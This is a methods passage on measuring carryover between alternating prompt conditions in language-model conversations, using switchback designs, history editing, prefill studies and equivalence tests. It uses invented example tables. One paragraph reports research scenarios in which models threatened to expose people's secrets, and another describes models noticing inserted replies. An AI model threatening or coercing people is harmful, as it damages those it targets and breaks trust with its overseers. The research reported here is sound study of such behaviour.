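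The shape of the decline therefore matters more than the number of turns discarded. *Data-Driven Switchback Experiments* (2024) describes this shape with a carryover kernel, which gives the size of the influence at each distance in time. The paper includes a uniform kernel and one that declines linearly. The skewed turns in Temkit's experiment had a lasting effect that resembles a uniform kernel, while the influence of a verdict in Li and Ding's experiment was much shorter. Neither study alternated instructions, so the carryover from an instruction could follow either pattern.

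Discarding is easier to justify if the software keeps only the most recent turns. With a limit of five earlier turns, the old condition's messages are all gone by the sixth turn of a new block. They could still have an indirect influence, because the model wrote some of the remaining replies while the old instruction was in its context. That influence would probably weaken with each further turn, much as Hu and Wager assume. If the experimenter can start a new conversation for each block, doing so is simpler and leaves no text from the other condition in the context.

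### Randomized blocks of fresh contexts

When every trial has a fresh context, each trial's score can depend only on its own condition. Zeng, Adjaho and colleagues (2026) formalize this in *Sequentially-Rerandomized Switchback Experiments* as a no-carryover assumption, in which the outcome at time t is the same under any two schedules that assign the same condition at time t. An online service has to argue that the assumption roughly holds in its market, whereas a prompt experimenter can make it hold by using fresh contexts, apart from the leaks discussed earlier.

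The paired scheme then becomes an ordinary randomized block experiment, like one that compares two fertilizers on neighbouring plots and tosses a coin for each pair to decide which plot gets which. Here each pair is two trials run close together in time, so comparing within pairs removes most of the effect of a model update. The hypothesis under test also becomes narrower. The schedule can change a score only through the condition on that trial, so a small p-value is evidence that the added sentence itself affects scores.

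The experimenter can restrict the randomization further, as long as the randomization test includes only assignments that meet the same restrictions. Zeng and colleagues work with regions that differ greatly, such as the Paris area and the rest of France, and redraw the assignment in each period until the two groups have similar past results. An experimenter comparing prompts with different questions under A and B could likewise redraw the assignment until the two sets of questions have similar lengths.

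A graph is enough for the fresh-context results in the table, because the two data paths never cross. The p-value of 0.031 adds very little, and mostly reflects the use of only five blocks.

A test is more useful when the paths cross, when the experimenter is comparing many prompts, or when readers might disagree about the graph. Manolov and colleagues warn that analysts often judge the same graph differently and that the way it is drawn can affect their judgement. Suppose the sentence raised the rate of admissions only from 40% to 45%. Percentages based on 20 replies would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 11 points, so the two paths would cross repeatedly and a reader would probably see no effect. A two-sided test at the 5% level needs about 1,500 replies per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference. With that many replies from fresh contexts, a standard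 comparison of two proportions gives nearly the same p-value as a randomization test.

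## Measuring carryover directly

A well-chosen schedule can limit the bias from carryover, but it doesn't show how much carryover there is. To measure it, the experimenter must change what comes before a trial and see whether that trial's result changes. Barlow and Hayes take two ways of doing this from Murray Sidman's *Tactics of Scientific Research* (1960), a handbook on single-subject experiments. They also suggest comparing fast and slow alternation to detect the effects of switching.

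### Independent verification

In independent verification, the experimenter presents one condition alone and compares the results with those for the same condition inside the alternation. In the classroom study, the adults could have ignored the boy's misbehaviour for a week, with no time-outs, and checked whether he behaved as he had when they alternated ignoring with time-outs. But he would still have remembered the earlier time-outs, and another child might have responded differently. An experimenter can test the same language model with and without the earlier trials in its context.

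In the invented ten-trial table, trial 9 was an A trial. The rate of admissions was 75% in the shared conversation and 40% in fresh contexts, so something about the shared conversation added 35 points. The B trials might not be the cause, because any conversation contains eight earlier questions and replies by turn 9. The experimenter should therefore also run conversations that contain only A trials. If the rate on turn 9 of those conversations were 45%, length and repetition would explain 5 of the 35 points and the B trials would explain the other 30.

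### Functional manipulation

In functional manipulation, the experimenter changes the strength of one condition, keeps the other condition the same, and checks whether behavior under the unchanged condition shifts. In the running example, the experimenter could replace "Say so if you are unsure" with "Say you don't know unless you are certain" on the B turns. If the rate under B doesn't rise, the new wording isn't stronger. If the rate under A rises too, say from 50% to 58%, that is evidence of induction, while a fall would be evidence of contrast. If the rate under A doesn't change, the result is harder to interpret, because the milder sentence might already have raised that rate as far as it would go.

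The closest parallel with language models is an experiment in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* by Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025). This is a different Sinha from the one who led the grammar experiment. The researchers gave models a dictionary that paired common words with numbers. On each turn, the model got a word and had to add its number to a running total. The researchers filled the conversation history with answers in the usual format, varied the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy on turn 100. They scored only the latest addition, so an earlier mistake did not automatically make a later answer wrong.

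Even after an error-free history, accuracy was lower on turn 100 than on turn 1, a drop the researchers attribute to length. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers in the history rose. Three models with over 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect after an error-free history, but errors lowered their accuracy too. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because their written reasoning didn't refer back to those answers.

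A much smaller change can also have a lasting effect. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, had Qwen3-8B process a long series of records and number each one. Without interference, it made no numbering errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then raised a single number in the history by 10, around step 100. In all 20 runs, the model continued counting from the wrong number. When each later message began with the correct count, the model returned to it within two steps. This task requires the model to use its previous answer, so carryover is more likely than in a series of unrelated questions.

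### Fast and slow alternation

An experimenter can look for effects of switching by comparing conversations that change condition every turn with conversations that change every five turns. A difference between them isn't enough to show that switching matters, because carryover also affects the two schedules differently. Suppose a B turn adds 10 points to the next turn under either condition. As shown earlier, strict alternation then gives a difference of 20 points. In blocks of five, one in five A turns and four in five B turns follow a B turn. A then averages 42% and B averages 78%, a difference of 36 points, even though switching has no effect of its own.

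A better comparison asks the same A question after the order ABABABAB and after AAAABBBB. Both histories contain four turns of each condition and end with B, but the first switches seven times and the second once. If the rates differ, the cause could be the frequency of switching or carryover that lasts more than one turn, since the last four turns of AAAABBBB are all B.

### One question after four histories

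A single experiment can separate the effects of length, repetition and B's content. The experimenter puts the same A questions to the model in a fresh context, after four neutral turns, after four A turns and after four B turns. The model writes its own replies in each history. Suppose the rates of admissions are as follows:

| Before the A question | Rate of admissions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 40% |
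| Four neutral turns | 42% |
| Four A turns | 36% |
| Four B turns | 54% |

The neutral turns raise the rate by 2 points, which estimates the effect of having any conversation of that length. The rate is 6 points lower after A turns than after neutral turns. This is the effect of repetition, perhaps because most of the earlier replies were confident guesses and the model followed their example. The rate is 18 points higher after B turns than after A turns because of B's content, meaning the added sentence and the replies written under it. This 18-point difference is carryover as the earlier equations define it, with an A turn as the zero point, except that it comes from four turns rather than one.

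The three contrasts add up to 14 points, the difference between the B history and the fresh context. An experimenter who ran only those two cells would underestimate the influence of B's content, because repetition partly offset it. If repetition had lowered the rate by 20 points instead of 6, the two cells would have had the same rate.

Neutral turns need careful design. Serval inserted different kinds of text before each record to see what would disrupt the numbering. The median first error came at step 18 with a list of codes the model had already seen, and at step 114 with a longer passage of irrelevant prose. Serval first attributed the early errors to the list's content. In a follow-up, a list with the same layout but irrelevant codes caused errors just as early, at a median of step 15.5. The formal comparison was inconclusive, and Serval withdrew the claim.

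Neutral turns should therefore match the A and B turns in form as well as length, with a short request and a short reply. They also shouldn't teach the model anything about certainty. "What is the capital of Peru?" is a poor choice because the reply is an example of a confident answer. Asking the model to put a sentence into the past tense is better. The A turns will still be shorter than the B turns because they lack the added sentence, but the difference over four turns is only about 30 tokens.

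The experimenter should also ask B questions after the same histories. Suppose 66% of replies to B questions admit uncertainty after A turns and 72% after B turns. The added sentence raises the rate by 30 points after A turns (from 36% to 66%) but by only 18 after B turns (from 54% to 72%). Carryover is much stronger on A questions than on B questions, so even a balanced order such as ABBA would leave some bias. For models that report probabilities, the experimenter could replace the yes-or-no score with the sensitivity measure from Gupta and colleagues.

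### Editing the history to find the source

The 18 points of carryover could come from the added sentence, which the model may still be following, or from the model's earlier replies. To separate them, the experimenter has the model answer the same four earlier questions in two conversations, one with the added sentence and one without. Exchanging the replies between the two conversations creates two more histories. The same A question then follows each of the four:

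| Earlier messages | Replies written under A | Replies written under B |
|---|---|---|
| Without the added sentence | 36% | 47% |
| With the added sentence | 40% | 54% |

The top left and bottom right cells are the ordinary A and B histories. Keeping the sentence raises the rate by 4 points with the A replies and by 7 with the B replies, or 5.5 on average. Using the B replies instead of the A replies raises it by 11 points without the sentence and by 14 with it, or 12.5 on average. In this invented case, the replies account for about two-thirds of the carryover, so deleting the sentence from earlier messages would leave most of it in place.

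In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) found something similar within single replies. They gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint that favoured a wrong answer, such as a professor's opinion. They then deleted the hint, kept part of the reasoning the model had written with the hint present, and had the model continue. The more of this reasoning they kept, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, although the reasoning never mentioned the hint. They had selected 40 questions on which the hint worked, so the study shows that a deleted prompt can still influence a model through the text the model wrote in response to it, but not how often this happens.

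When trials use tools, the experimenter also has to restore any files that an agent changed during the edited turns. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) distinguishes editing only the record from restoring both the record and the environment to an earlier state.

### Replies the model did not write

The two mixed histories in the table never happened, and a model may treat them differently from a real conversation. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) studied this with harmless preferences, such as indie games or blockbusters. One test inserted an earlier reply that chose the option the model usually rejects, then asked for a final answer. In 28% of trials, Claude Opus 4.5 went back to its usual choice but did not identify the earlier reply as inserted when asked. The test used only questions on which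 the model's preference was stable, so the model would rarely have written such a reply itself, and there is no natural rate of reversal to compare with the 28%.

When Claude Opus 4.5 said that someone else had written its text, it was usually right. Across three ways of inserting text that opposed its preferences, it identified 9% to 35% of the insertions, and it never attributed its own text to someone else. Differences in style mainly affected whether models identified the insertion, while differences in preference mainly affected whether they returned to their usual answer. Software can also reveal an edit. In another test by Wang and colleagues, the evaluation program added hidden tags to some reloaded messages, and Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned them as a clue. The experimenter should therefore save and reload all four histories in the same way, including the two that need no editing.

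Even a model's own words can have less influence when they come from another conversation. Macar and colleagues studied scenarios in which models threatened to expose someone's secrets, and inserted sentences into the models' reasoning that might discourage this. Sentences written by hand, taken from other models or taken from the same model's reasoning in another run had little effect on average. Sentences the model itself generated at that point had much larger effects and sometimes eliminated the threats. If chat turns work the same way, exchanging replies between conversations will underestimate their influence. A mixed history that changes the answer is then good evidence that the inserted text can carry the influence, but an unchanged answer is only weak evidence against this.

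Replacing replies with unrelated text creates a different problem, because it adds an apparent malfunction to the history. When Huang and colleagues substituted filler for GPT-5.2's earlier replies, the model treated the filler as its own, and one new reply contained an apology for the "unrelated garbage text". They also found that removing earlier replies lowered quality modestly when the replies came from the original dataset, but often made little difference when the tested model had written them.

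A more natural method is to select from replies that the model produces. To build a history that has the added sentence but only confident guesses, the experimenter can regenerate the reply on each B turn until it is a guess. At a 70% rate of admissions, this takes about three attempts per turn. An A history in which every reply admits uncertainty takes two or three attempts per turn. The model then wrote every reply in the position where it appears. The histories are still unusual, since four guesses in a row would occur in fewer than 1% of B conversations if the replies were independent. The method also varies only whether the replies admit uncertainty, so any influence of their length or tone would need a separate test.

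### Sample size and equivalence

About 120 conversations per history give an 80% chance of detecting the 18-point difference between the A and B histories at the 5% level. Finding the source of that difference takes more data because the separate influences are smaller. Detecting the 5.5-point average effect of keeping the added sentence takes about 630 conversations in each of the four cells.

These figures assume that each reply comes from its own history. Generating ten replies from one saved history takes less compute, but the replies all share whatever was unusual about that history. If replies from the same history have a correlation of 0.1, 1,000 replies in groups of ten carry about as much information as 530 independent ones.

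A small experiment can easily miss carryover. Suppose that, with 100 conversations per history, the rate is 40% after A turns and 44% after B turns. The p-value is about 0.57, but the 95% confidence interval for the carryover runs from −10 to +18 points. Under strict alternation, carryover of 18 points would reduce a 30-point effect to 12 points. As with the carryover test for AB/BA designs, a non-significant result may only mean that the sample was too small.

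Serval reports making this mistake in a pre-registered criterion, which would count one measure as a repair if errors did not increase significantly over the run (p > 0.05). Serval later pointed out that such a criterion is easier to meet when there are fewer errors, so low statistical power makes a measure more likely to pass. Small samples leave uncertainty even when no errors occur. In another of Serval's tests, none of 20 runs had a numbering error, but the 95% interval for the true proportion of runs with errors still extended to 17%.

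An equivalence test checks whether carryover is small enough to ignore. Before collecting data, the experimenter chooses the lower and upper bounds within which carryover would count as negligible. Two one-sided tests then check whether the carryover is above the lower bound and below the upper one. If both tests are significant at the 5% level, the data support treating the carryover as negligible. This is equivalent to checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside the bounds.

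The bounds should depend on the size of the effect under study. In the running example, a reasonable choice is ±6 points, a fifth of the isolated effect. Under strict alternation, if carryover is within those bounds, the measured difference would stay between 24 and 36 points. If there is no carryover, about 1,140 conversations per history give an 80% chance of showing that carryover lies within the bounds. If the added sentence raised the rate by only 5 points, the bounds would shrink to ±1 point, and the test would need about 41,000 conversations per history.

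Fitch used this kind of test on the effect of document order, with bounds of ±0.15 nats, and could not show equivalence in any of the ten conditions. In eight of them, the 90% interval lay entirely beyond the bound, so those effects were larger than what Fitch had defined as trivial. In the other two, the interval crossed the bound, so the effect may or may not have been trivial. Fitch notes that equivalence tests are standard in psychology but rare in evaluations of language models.

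### Choosing a design from the results

If the interval for carryover lies inside the bounds for both A and B questions, the experimenter can keep alternating conditions within one context. This applies only to the model and the kind of history tested, so a result from four earlier turns doesn't justify alternating over forty. Answers after the neutral history may still differ from answers in a fresh context. A balanced order can then still compare the conditions fairly, but each condition's rate describes questions asked partway through a conversation, not at the start.

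If the interval lies entirely outside the bounds, as it would with 18 points of carryover and enough data, the experimenter should reset the context before every trial to measure the isolated effect. If the interval crosses a bound, the experimenter can either collect more data or reset. Resetting is usually better, because showing that carryover is negligible can take far more conversations than measuring the isolated effect, which needs only about 40 trials per condition here.

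When people will use the prompt in long conversations, carryover is worth reporting as a separate finding, and the report should give the history along with each effect. In this example, the added sentence raises the rate of admissions by 30 points after four plain questions and by 18 points after four questions that included it. The rate on a plain question is 54% after four questions with the sentence and 36% after four without it. A developer could use these figures to decide whether to repeat the sentence in every message or include it occasionally.
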